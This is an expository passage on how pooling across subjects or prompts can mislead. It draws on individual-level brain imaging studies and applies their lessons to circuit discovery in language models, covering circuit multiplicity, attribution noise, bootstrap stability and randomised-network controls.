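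Braga and Buckner (2017), in *Parallel Interdigitated Distributed Networks within the Individual Estimated by Intrinsic Functional Connectivity*, re-examined the default network (also called the default mode network), a set of regions spread across the brain that tends to be more active when people rest or let their minds wander. They scanned four women 24 times each and looked for structure in half of each person's sessions. Starting from two neighbouring points in the left frontal lobe, they found two separate networks where group maps show one. The networks ran side by side through nine zones of the cortex, and only one was connected to a region next to the hippocampus, a structure important for memory.

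Braga and Buckner then tested the division on the other twelve sessions. They chose points in five parts of the brain and checked whether the points from each network correlated more strongly with that network's starting point than with the other's. The expected interaction was significant in all 20 tests (five for each person), though in a few the crossover was weak. When they applied one person's points to another person's scans, the clear division into two networks largely disappeared, even though both people had it. The networks are so close together that a small shift moves a point from one into the other, which explains why averaging over people merges them.

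A later study by the same laboratory, *Parallel distributed networks resolved at high resolution reveal close juxtaposition*, found both networks in all five of its participants. Braga and Buckner also divided two other well-known networks in the same way, but the division was clear in only two of their four participants. They expect that sharper scans might split the networks further, so the individual maps aren't final either.

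The group map was still useful. Most of the smaller networks lay inside the borders of the group network they came from, so individual analysis divided the old map more finely without overturning it. The group map showed roughly where the default network lies, but concluding from it that the default network is a single system would be wrong for all four women.

### Why a relation across people may fail within a person

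Localisers and precision mapping deal with differences in location. Even if every region were perfectly aligned, a group analysis could still mislead researchers about how a region's activity relates to behaviour. People who do a task quickly also tend to do it more accurately because they are more skilled, but when one person tries to go faster, accuracy usually falls because they trade care for speed.

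The following invented figures show how the sign of a relation can reverse. Each of three people completes one fast trial and one slow trial, and the researcher records the reaction time and the activity of one brain region:

| Person | Fast trial | Slow trial | Person's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 350 ms, activity 1.5 | 450 ms, activity 0.5 | 400 ms, activity 1 |
| B | 450 ms, activity 2.5 | 550 ms, activity 1.5 | 500 ms, activity 2 |
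| C | 550 ms, activity 3.5 | 650 ms, activity 2.5 | 600 ms, activity 3 |

Activity rises by 1 per 100 ms across the averages but falls by 1 per 100 ms within each person. A single regression on all six trials gives a rise of about 0.45 per 100 ms, which describes neither relation. Adding more people like these would make that estimate more precise but no closer to the relation within a person.

Psychologists call a process ergodic if patterns across people match patterns within a person over time. This requires that everyone follows the same statistical model and that the model's properties stay constant over time. When a relation reverses between the two levels, as in the table, researchers call it Simpson's paradox.

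In *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*, Mistry, Branigan and colleagues (2026) looked for such reversals in the brain scans of 4,423 children aged 9 or 10. The children pressed a button when they saw an arrow, but had to hold back if a stop signal followed. Each child completed 360 trials, 60 of which had a stop signal. To compare children, the researchers correlated each child's average reaction time with average brain activation. To study changes within a child, they related reaction times to brain activity from trial to trial.

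Children who were slower on average had more activation in the default mode network. But on trials when a child was slower than usual, that network tended to be less active. Both relations were statistically significant. The comparison between children doesn't show what the network does during a slow response, although it may help explain why some children are slower than others.

The two analyses measured activity differently. The comparison between children used the difference in activation between successful stops and ordinary responses, while the analysis within children used the signal on each trial. This could have produced some of the disagreement, so Mistry and colleagues tried three other measures of average activation. They compared all four measures of activation with four measures of behaviour. The two levels of analysis disagreed in all 16 comparisons, though not always with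 opposite signs. In some networks, activity was related to behaviour within children but not between them.

The results within children were themselves averaged over thousands of children, which could also mislead. Mistry and colleagues used a model of behaviour to estimate how long each child took to stop on each trial. They divided the children by whether their expectation of a stop signal rose or fell as ordinary trials went by. On trials when stopping took longer, activity in the default mode network tended to be higher in one group and lower in the other, and the relation was not significant in the full sample. Analysing each person separately therefore doesn't remove the problem of pooling if researchers average the individual results without checking whether they agree.

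### What individual analysis costs

Precision mapping takes a lot of scanner time, which usually costs at least $600 an hour, according to The Transmitter's *Lengthy scans yield detailed maps of individual brains*. At that rate, the 110 hours of resting and task scans that Gordon and colleagues collected would have cost at least $66,000. They paid about $12,000 because their university charged 90% less after midnight. They recruited colleagues willing to be scanned then, and the group called itself the Midnight Scan Club.

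Because of the expense, studies usually include few people, so it is hard to know how common a finding is. All four of Braga and Buckner's participants were right-handed women aged 21 to 26. Even in a random sample, finding a feature in all four people would be consistent, at the usual 95% level, with only about 47% of the population having it. Larger studies can help. *A precision functional atlas of personalized network topography and probabilities* provides individual network maps for more than 9,900 people, though without ten hours of data from each person.

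Localisers need much less scanning time, and *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network* describes one example. But a localiser can only find a region for a function that the researcher has already thought of. A contrast between sentences and nonwords finds voxels that respond more to sentences, but it would miss a division within the language network that affects both conditions equally. Someone who wants to discover new regions needs a whole-brain analysis or long recordings, and can then design a localiser for what they find.

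### What this could mean for prompts

No study described in this section tested a language model, so any conclusion about circuits is an inference. Mistry and colleagues mention in closing that their findings may matter for interpreting artificial neural networks, but they don't develop the idea.

If prompts resemble people in the relevant way, researchers should trace each prompt before pooling results, and match components by the job they do. Heads don't move between prompts, so a localiser would have to select them by function rather than location. For IOI, a researcher could use one set of names to find the heads that copy the name they attend to on a given sentence, then measure those heads' effects with different names, because rerunning the identical prompt provides no independent data. The researcher should also record which heads were selected on each sentence. Otherwise, two sentences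 that rely on different heads for the same job would look alike, a problem Friston and Henson warned about with brains.

As the reversal in the children's data suggests, a correlation across prompts can't replace an intervention on each one. Suppose the heads in GPT-2 small that lower the correct name's logit are most active on prompts where the model is already confident. Their activity would then rise with the logit difference across prompts, and a researcher might conclude that they help the model. Patching one of them on a single prompt could show the opposite, because removing its contribution would raise the logit difference.

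## The view that different circuits can be the same mechanism

When circuits traced on different inputs fall into clusters, as they do in IOI, researchers may conclude that the model computes the answer in several ways. Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that different edges are not enough to support that conclusion. A model may contain several routes to the same result, and a search may pick one route on some inputs and another on others. Grouping inputs by their circuits could then separate inputs that the model processes the same way.

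### How one model can yield several circuits

Suppose two heads, P and Q, both copy "Mary" to the output, and either one is enough for the right answer. If ACDC tests P's edge first, the output hardly changes because Q is still active, so ACDC deletes P's edge and must then keep Q's. If it tests Q's edge first, it keeps P's instead. The two circuits differ even though the model and the prompts are the same.

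*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that the circuit ACDC returns depends on the order in which it visits the heads within each layer. This order is arbitrary, because the heads in a layer work in parallel. Across repeated runs on IOI in GPT-2 small, with the same threshold and only this order changed, the circuits had 353 edges on average. Only 174 edges appeared in all of them, while 608 appeared in at least one.

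Testing parts one at a time can also leave unnecessary parts in a circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of a network with three hidden units that computes

output = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x

where ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. When x is 2, the output is 2 − 2 + 2 = 2. Removing the first unit gives 0, removing the second gives 4, and removing the third gives 0. A search that removes one unit at a time therefore keeps all three. But the first two always cancel, so the third unit alone gives the right output for every x.

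Some newer methods are designed to find several circuits. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one such search on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. ACDC returned one circuit per subject, while the new search returned a family of different circuits that kept similar shares of the model's accuracy on the prompts used for the search.

### A copying task with rare and common words

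To test whether different circuits imply different computations, Bayat Makou and colleagues used a copying task, which let them vary the inputs while keeping the task the same. Each prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten more random words, and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the sixth word, whatever the words mean.

The researchers sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the Pythia models' training data. The bands were centred on values from about 2 to about 100 occurrences per million tokens. A fifth, control condition mixed words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. Every word was in lower case, and the bands had the same distribution of word lengths.

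They then ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model and condition, they drew three separate sets of words and prompts, which gave 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 circuits. The four larger models answered at least 92.9% of prompts correctly in every band. The smallest answered only 30% to 67% correctly, so its results are harder to interpret.

At first, the circuits seemed specialised. In Pythia-1.4B, the average Jaccard overlap between circuits from different bands was only 0.366. Circuits for rarer words were also slightly larger in the four larger models, and they worked better on common words than circuits for common words did on rarer ones. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on the two more common bands, while circuits from the more common bands were 71.7% accurate on the rarer ones.

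However, circuits from the same band differed almost as much as circuits from different bands. Same-band circuits in Pythia-1.4B had an average overlap of 0.385. The gap between same-band and different-band overlap was statistically reliable in all five models but never exceeded 0.032, so word frequency did not explain most of the variation.

### Whether the different edges do different things

Bayat Makou and colleagues next tested the edges that ACDC had selected in only one condition. They started with the edges found in all five conditions, added the edges specific to one condition, and measured the rise in accuracy. They called the following ratio transfer efficiency:

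transfer efficiency = (mean rise on the other conditions) / (rise on the edges' own condition)

In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own condition and 73.3 points on the others, while the same number of random edges raised it by only 1 point. The transfer efficiency, which is the gain on the other conditions divided by the gain on the edges' own condition, was 97%. It would be close to 0 for edges that were useful only for rare words.

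| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Share of a circuit's edges found in all five conditions | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 73.7% | 81.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 50.7% | 92.6% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 36.4% | 96.4% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 38.9% | 94.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 27.2% | 97.0% |

The largest model had the lowest overlap and the highest transfer efficiency. Someone who looked only at overlap would have found the strongest evidence of specialisation in this model, even though the functional evidence for it was weaker there than in any other model.

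The edges still helped their own condition slightly more, by 1.6 to 2.9 points. This advantage shrank to at most 1.2 points when the researchers ablated with zeros instead of values from a counterfactual prompt. That check is weak for the three largest models, because under zero ablation the added edges raised accuracy by less than half a point on any condition. When the researchers ablated with average activations, the advantage was not statistically significant, but transfer efficiency in Pythia-1.4B fell to 66%. The main results show that any specialisation is small, but the other two forms of ablation do little to rule it out completely.

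The edges found in all five conditions recovered 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. But edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% in every model above 70M. If a model has several routes and ACDC picks different ones on different runs, keeping only the edges shared by all runs removes edges from every route, while a majority rule can keep a working route. A majority rule is therefore a good way to build a pooled circuit for this task.

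The shared edges also make sense as a copying mechanism. In a well-known version, one head records which word came before each word, and a later induction head uses this record to find the earlier sequence and copy the word that followed it. All 25 heads in Pythia-1.4B with the attention pattern typical of induction heads belonged to the core found in every condition.

### Swapping activations between bands

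If a model handles rare and common words in the same way, it should be possible to swap its internal state between them. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with interchange interventions. They replaced the residual stream at the final token of one prompt with that from another prompt, then checked whether the model gave the second prompt's answer. At the best layer, it did so at least 94% of the time for every pair of frequency bands in the four larger models. Success rates for swaps between bands and within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

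The best layers were at or near the end of each model, where the residual stream probably already contains the answer. The swaps therefore show that the model represents answers from different bands in the same format, but provide less evidence about the steps that produced those answers.

The bands did differ in when the model settled on its answer, which researchers can measure by converting the residual stream at each layer into a prediction. The model settled 78% to 90% of the way through its layers for rare words, and 61% to 72% of the way through for common words. The same circuit may therefore handle both kinds of word but take more layers to reach an answer for rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues could not explain the delay.

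### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

These accuracies come from edge-level evaluation, which ablates every edge outside the circuit. Many circuit studies use a looser test that Bayat Makou and colleagues call source-level evaluation. It keeps every edge leaving a component if the circuit contains at least one of them.

Suppose that in a small graph, component A feeds B, C and the output, and B and C also feed the output. The full model's logit difference is 4, of which A contributes 2 directly, 1 through B and 1 through C. A search returns the circuit A → B → output.

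| Edge | In the circuit | Kept at edge level | Kept at source level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B → output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A → output | No | No | Yes |
| A → C | No | No | Yes |
| C → output | No | No | No |
| **Logit difference** | | **1** | **3** |

The circuit reproduces a quarter of the model's logit difference at edge level but three quarters at source level. The extra 2 comes from an edge that the search did not select.

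Source-level evaluation can also make different circuits look identical. A circuit with the edges A → output and B → output has the same two source components, so it also scores 3 at source level. At edge level it scores 2, because B no longer receives anything useful from A.

The effect was largest in Pythia-1.4B. The edges found in all five conditions had an accuracy of about 12% at edge level, and source-level evaluation raised it by 85 percentage points, compared with 22 points in Pythia-70M. Those edges were few, but they started from many components, and source-level evaluation restored all the other edges leaving those components. A transfer test at source level would therefore be unconvincing, since edges outside the circuit could be responsible for most of the accuracy.

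### A second task and a task with two known rules

Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the main tests on subject–verb agreement. In a prompt such as "The keys near the cabinet", the model has to choose "are" over "is" even though the nearest noun is singular. The researchers again extracted 75 circuits, but could match word lengths in only three frequency bands, where transfer efficiency was between 94% and 99%. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions again recovered almost all of the circuits' accuracy.

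Only Pythia-410M showed a statistically significant advantage (1.9 points) for a circuit's own band. Circuits for rare words were no longer consistently larger, and in four of the five models, circuits now transferred better from common words to rare ones. So the lopsided transfer in the copying task seems specific to that task. The researchers did not repeat the interchange interventions on agreement.

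High transfer would mean little if the tests could never detect different mechanisms. To check that they could, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of each prompt determined which rule applied. Under one rule, the model had to find the earlier occurrence of the last token and copy the token that followed it. Under the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and look up the last token in a table it had memorised.

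Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating attention heads damaged copying but not the memorised answers, while ablating MLP blocks did the opposite. When the researchers ran their usual pipeline on these six, circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for circuits for different rules. Transfer efficiency between rules was −0.056, so edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

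This shows that the tests can detect two clearly separate mechanisms, but not that they would detect subtler differences in a pretrained model, where two mechanisms may share most of their parts.

### Two IOI circuits with few edges in common

Chen and colleagues kept the task fixed and deliberately searched for circuits that differed. Their method learns a number lₑ for each edge e, and a function σ turns it into a value between 0 and 1 that says how strongly the search favours keeping the edge. The loss rewards correct answers and small circuits, and also rewards circuits whose removal leaves the model guessing. After finding a first circuit R, they add a penalty for using its edges again:

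overlap penalty = (1/|E|) Σ σ(lₑ), summed over the edges e in R

where |E| is the number of edges in the model. They ablate everything outside the circuit with zeros, and call a circuit that can do the task under these conditions a sheaf.

In GPT-2 small, this produced two IOI circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject on every prompt. They shared only 96 of the 2,351 edges found in either, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46 edges. The circuits' components overlapped more, at 64%, so the circuits differed mainly in how those components were connected.

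Without the penalty, the circuits from two runs with different random starting points overlapped by 18.5%. The penalty therefore made the circuits more different, but they were already far from identical. Chen and colleagues found similar pairs of circuits for the other tasks they tested, with overlaps between 5% and 11%.

The number of circuits that count as successful depends on the criterion. A circuit scores 100% if it ranks "Mary" above "John", even if it otherwise behaves quite differently from the model. With another search method, IOI circuits varied less under a stricter criterion. The lowest overlap between two circuits was 0.34 when each had to match the model's full output distribution, and 0.06 when each only had to predict the right name.

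The two circuits are also less independent than their small overlap suggests. Removing the first circuit from the model and keeping everything else reduced accuracy to 46%, about what guessing would give, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained. The second circuit did not make up for the loss of the first, either because some of the 96 shared edges are vital to both circuits or because other edges interfere with the second circuit unless they are ablated too.

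### Twenty circuits and a core of three edges

Chen and colleagues extended the search to 20 IOI circuits. With the overlap penalty, the circuits had an average of 929 edges and an average accuracy of 99.6%. Together they used 7,382 edges, only 11 of which appeared in all 20 circuits. Without the penalty, they used 6,560 edges, 20 of which appeared in every circuit. The researchers take the shrinking intersection as evidence that the circuits do not converge on a common core.

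This is weak evidence, because intersecting many circuits also removes useful edges that a search misses only occasionally. The 11 edges common to all 20 circuits are more informative. Even one such edge would be extremely unlikely in random circuits of this size, and these 11 were shared despite a penalty on reusing edges. On their own, they had an accuracy of over 90%.

Chen and colleagues searched within these 11 edges and found a circuit of only three. It runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to the value input of one attention head, then to the output, and its accuracy was 86.7%. Removing all three edges from the full model reduced accuracy to 31%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

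Removing any one of the three edges left accuracy at 99.8% or more, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. If the edges worked only as a chain, removing one would break it, and removing a second should make no further difference. So at least some of them probably also affect the answer by other routes.

When the researchers banned all three edges, their search could no longer find an IOI circuit with an accuracy above 80%. But when they split IOI by name order and searched each half separately, they found accurate circuits that avoided all three edges and used less than 3.5% of the model's edges. They conclude that the core seems essential only when IOI is treated as a single task. The result also gives some support to researchers who want to keep the two name orders apart, because alternatives were easier to find for each order than for both together.

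### The theoretical argument

Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that models should have many circuits with little overlap. They approximate a circuit's effect on the logits as a sum of contributions from its edges. Large models have so many possible circuits that some of these sums must be nearly equal.

For example, there are 184,756 ways to choose 10 edges out of 20. If the effect of each resulting circuit on one prompt falls into one of 1,000 narrow intervals, at least one interval must contain at least 185 circuits. When an interval contains enough circuits, some of them must share few edges. Small differences in their logits need not change the answer. If the correct token's logit exceeds every other token's by at least γ, and a circuit changes each logit by less than γ/2, the correct token still ranks first.

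The argument leaves out the model's normalisation layers and assumes that edge contributions add up nearly linearly, which is a strong assumption for circuits that remove 97% of the edges. The guarantee also weakens as the number of prompts grows. With two prompts, the example has a million combinations of intervals, more than the number of circuits, so no two circuits have to match.

A larger gap is that the counting argument shows only that two circuits match each other, not that either matches the full model. The proof fills this gap by separately assuming a limit on how far the circuits' logits can be from the model's. The theory makes multiple circuits plausible, but the experiments are better evidence that they exist.

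### Active alternatives and backups

Bayat Makou and colleagues borrow the term degeneracy from biology, where it means that different structures can perform the same function. They distinguish three reasons why circuits might vary: the search may be unstable, the model may have several minimal circuits that work equally well, or the model may contain several independent pathways. They find direct support for the first two. Their results are consistent with the third, but confirming it would require targeted ablation of several circuits.

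Such pathways could all be active in an ordinary run, or some could become important only after damage, as the backup name mover heads in IOI do. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) reports a similar effect during factual recall, where one attention layer increased its contribution when another was knocked out.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) shows how to measure this compensation. Suppose a head adds 0.5 directly to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The rest of the model has then made up about 0.3. A researcher could check whether another head is a backup or was already active by measuring its contribution before and after the ablation. A head whose contribution rises from 0.1 to 0.4 is acting as a backup, whereas one that contributes 0.5 both times was already active.

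Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits are alternatives active in normal operation rather than backups. Their main experiments don't establish this, because they run each circuit with every other edge set to zero. The remaining components may respond to such severe damage as backup heads do. Measuring what both circuits contribute in the intact model would be a more direct test.

### Whether the intact model uses these circuits

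A circuit that can do a task may not be what the model normally uses to do it. For example, the only attention head in the three-edge circuit is head 7 in layer 10, which Wang and colleagues had identified as one of the heads that lower the correct name's logit in the intact model. In the three-edge circuit, nothing reaches the head's query or key, so it should attend equally to every token. A head that suppresses the names it attends to would then suppress "John" twice and "Mary" once, leaving "Mary" ahead. If this explanation is right, the circuit gets the correct answer by using a head that normally lowers that answer's logit.

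The copying circuits are less open to this objection. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared activations in each circuit with those in the full model and found a median similarity of at least 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. In models above 70M parameters, pairs of circuits also agreed 78% to 93% of the time on whether the model would answer a prompt correctly. Neither result proves that the circuits follow the same steps as the model, but a shortcut like the one above would probably have changed the activations more.

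Other evidence suggests that different circuits are not always interchangeable. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, traced IOI in GPT-2 small under thousands of combinations of published settings, such as the ablation method and the evaluation metric. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of its edges, and functional agreement between circuits was 0.015 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Mahale concludes that the circuits were not one mechanism described in different ways.

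Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and changed the inputs, while Mahale mainly changed the method. About a third of Mahale's circuits had only 10 edges, and more than half came from a metric that 3,947 of 3,960 candidates passed, so many of them may have been poor circuits. The results leave open whether faithful circuits can share a mechanism, but they show that researchers have to test this each time.

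It would help to have a definition of "the same mechanism" that doesn't depend on edges. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two descriptions of a computation are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. To approximate this, they make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit. They then check how often a model's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other model. If this happens in a share p of comparisons, the score is

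congruity = 1 − |2p − 1|

Congruity is 0 when a model is always closer to its own variant (p = 1) and 1 when the variant and the other model are equally close (p = 0.5). On IOI, average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two, which fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. The method compares whole models, so researchers would have to adapt it to compare circuits for different inputs in a single model.

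### What the copying experiments leave open

ACDC keeps or removes each edge at all token positions together. If a model used the same edge at one position for rare words and at another for common words, a transferred circuit would keep it at both, and the transfer test would not detect the difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues also didn't test features within a component. A head could carry one signal for rare words and a different one for common words while the circuit's edges stayed the same. Their transfer test could reliably detect only advantages of at least about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

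They studied one family of models and one kind of variation, word frequency, which they expected to leave the task unchanged. Changing the order of the names in IOI alters the structure of the prompt, so the model is more likely to handle the two orders differently. Rai and colleagues found that circuits for some variants of IOI failed on other variants and vice versa, which never happened between frequency bands in the larger Pythia models.

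## How to tell a real difference between inputs from noise

Circuits traced on two prompts may differ because the model processes the prompts differently, because the scores used to find the circuits contain errors, or because the search chose arbitrarily between circuits that work equally well. You can't tell which from low overlap alone.

### Variation between prompts and error on one prompt

Méloux and colleagues measured how much an edge's true effect changes from prompt to prompt. On each IOI and Greater-Than prompt, they patched the edges of GPT-2 small one at a time, which gives each edge's exact effect for that prompt and its counterfactual. The standard deviation of an edge's scores across prompts was often about half their mean. When they estimated the same effects with edge attribution patching (EAP), the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

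Let s be an edge's exact score on a prompt and ε the error in the estimate for that prompt. The variance of the estimates across prompts is then

Var(s + ε) = Var(s) + Var(ε) + 2 Cov(s, ε)

If the errors in an edge's estimated scores are uncorrelated with its exact scores, the variance of the estimates across prompts is the variance of the exact scores plus the variance of the errors. Only the first is real variation between prompts. Suppose the exact scores have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the errors have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The estimates then have a variance of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 and a standard deviation of about 0.45. Four fifths of the variance is error, but someone who saw only the estimates could mistake it for differences between prompts.

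Unlike the independent errors in this example, EAP's errors depend on the exact scores. Méloux and colleagues found that EAP's scores generally had a lower mean and a lower standard deviation than the exact ones. Independent errors would have raised the standard deviation, so EAP must tend to underestimate an edge most on the prompts where the edge matters most. The relative variation grew because the mean fell by a larger proportion than the standard deviation.

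Even when scores are exact, wide variation in them is weak evidence of different mechanisms. An edge that scores 0.6 on half the prompts and 0.2 on the other half also has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If the two halves match the two name orders, the model may treat the orders differently. If they don't correspond to any difference in the prompts' structure, the edge may simply matter more with some names than with others.

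Better estimates can remove some of the variation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, proposed a change to EAP-IG, which multiplies an edge's total change in activation by the average gradient between the two prompts. Their method, CEAP, multiplies the change at each step by the gradient at that step:

score = Σ ∇Lₖ · (zₖ₊₁ − zₖ)

Here zₖ and ∇Lₖ are the activation and gradient at step k. Suppose there are two steps. In the first, the activation rises from 0 to 1 and the gradient is 2. In the second, the activation stays at 1 and the gradient is 0. The edge's true contribution is 2. CEAP gives 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2, while EAP-IG gives 1 × (2 + 0)/2 = 1.

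For each task, Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the circuits found on each set. CEAP's circuits overlapped across sets about as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. Some of the instability of EAP-IG's circuits therefore comes from the scoring method rather than the model.

### What resampling does to a circuit

Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap to find out how unstable scores affect whole circuits. They drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, with replacement, and ran the full EAP-IG pipeline on each. Some prompts appear several times in a bootstrap dataset and others not at all, which imitates the chance variation between one collected set of prompts and another. The team also generated new datasets from the same source and, for two tasks, paraphrased the prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard overlap between circuits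 from each procedure.

| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-Than, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Subject–verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
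| Subject–verb agreement, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Subject–verb agreement, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |

Paraphrasing changed the circuits less than resampling the same prompts did. Across the five rows with all three figures, the average overlap was 0.80 for paraphrases and 0.43 for bootstrap resamples. Taken at face value, these figures put the differences between phrasings well within sampling noise.

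However, the bootstrap circuits were also much less accurate. For IOI in Llama 3.2 1B, they gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with about 16% for the other two procedures. Resampling alone should not quadruple the error rate. The runs may have differed in some other way, such as the number of prompts, so the bootstrap figures may overstate the noise.

Overlap also falls quickly when circuits are small. Two six-edge circuits that share five edges have an overlap of 5/7, or 0.71, which is below the 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. When they tried seven settings of the method on IOI in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, the circuits had between 3 and 12 edges. Each circuit also disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so we can learn little from the circuits' differences about how the model does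 the task.

The choice of settings can matter as much as the choice of prompts. Méloux and colleagues found 330 circuits for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small while varying several choices at once. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, so the circuits all came from a small part of the model. But just seven edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. We would expect this if many circuits worked equally well, but Méloux and colleagues point out that instability doesn't prove it, because more data or better estimates might make the circuits converge.

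### Edges that survive every pruning setting

Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, isolated one source of variation by keeping the prompt and its attribution graph fixed and changing only how strictly to prune the graph. This procedure, called config-bagging, prunes the graph under B settings and gives each edge a stability score:

stability = (number of settings that keep the edge) / B

The consensus circuit contains only the edges with a stability of 1, meaning those kept at every setting. Each setting has one threshold for nodes and another for edges. If both thresholds always become stricter together, the looser settings may keep everything that the strictest one keeps, and the consensus is then just the strictest setting's circuit. Parekh avoided this by pairing strict node thresholds with loose edge thresholds in some settings and doing the reverse in others.

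With nine such settings, circuits for the same prompt had an average overlap of only about 0.34, but their consensus carried 81% of the total edge weight in Gemma 2 2B's graphs and 89% in Llama 3.2 1B's. All the prompts were short factual questions.

Parekh reports that the consensus was about 40 times smaller than the union of the circuits. In a separate test, Parekh patched the consensus nodes' activations from a prompt with a different answer into the original prompt. This shifted the output towards the other answer by 19.4 logits on average, compared with 6.8 for random nodes and 1.6 for nodes of similar influence. Both results seem to come from a version with three settings that did become stricter together, so they are better evidence for the strictest setting's circuit than for agreement between settings.

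Config-bagging can't correct an error in the attribution graph, since every setting starts from the same graph. It also can't show whether an edge matters on another prompt. But a researcher could apply it to each of two prompts before comparing them, and any remaining difference would be less likely to depend on the thresholds.

### A dead salmon and repeat scans

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis reported that some voxels predicted which emotional situations the salmon was viewing, because it tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, since many of its methods give plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, which have learned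 nothing.

Their basic remedy is to run the same analysis on B randomised copies of the network and calculate

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomised copies of a model, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. One test used simple classifiers trained to tell from the activations of BERT, an older language model, whether a film review was positive. The classifiers for every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than those trained on randomised copies.

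A researcher who finds that per-input circuits cluster by the order of names in the prompt could compare them with circuits from a randomised network. If those circuits also cluster by name order, the clusters may reflect the layout of the prompts rather than anything the model has learned.

Randomised networks don't help choose between explanations that fit the real network equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the output on every input, as does one with only B. Testing more inputs can't show which circuit is right, and neither can preferring the smaller one, because they are the same size.

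Interventions can show which circuit is right. If the input is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both units predicts the result of every intervention.

Brain imaging researchers can also check whether individual differences are random by scanning the same people again. Michael Miller's group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, found that individuals' activation patterns looked very different from the group map, well beyond any anatomical variation that registration had failed to correct. Each person's pattern was stable over an extended period, which suggests that the differences were systematic.

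A useful repeat of a circuit analysis has to change something that shouldn't matter, such as the names in an IOI sentence or the order in which ACDC visits the heads, because rerunning EAP-IG on the identical prompt would produce the same scores with the same errors. Finding the same circuit after such a change rules out only random error. If EAP-IG consistently underestimates an edge when the subject comes first, it will still do so when the names change.

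### Why studies of transfer disagree

Wu and colleagues also traced separate circuits for 1,000 prompts written with different sentence templates. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with circuits that overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. Wu and colleagues concluded that a comprehensive circuit for a task might be impossible to find, since people can phrase a task in countless ways.

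Bayat Makou and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about rare and common words, while Rai and colleagues found that only 43 of 136 pairs of task variants transferred in both directions. These studies differ in several ways:

| Study | Tasks | What changed in the prompts | Method | Measure | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Copying, agreement | Word frequency | ACDC | Accuracy | Pythia, 70M to 1.4B | Edges specific to one band help the others almost equally |
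| Rai and colleagues | IOI, entity binding, addition, sequence completion | Syntax, complexity or subject matter | EAP-IG | Faithfulness, from logit differences | GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | Most pairs transfer in one direction only |
| Wu and colleagues | Agreement, IOI, Greater-Than | Sentence template | CEAP | Edge overlap | GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M | Different templates have different circuits |
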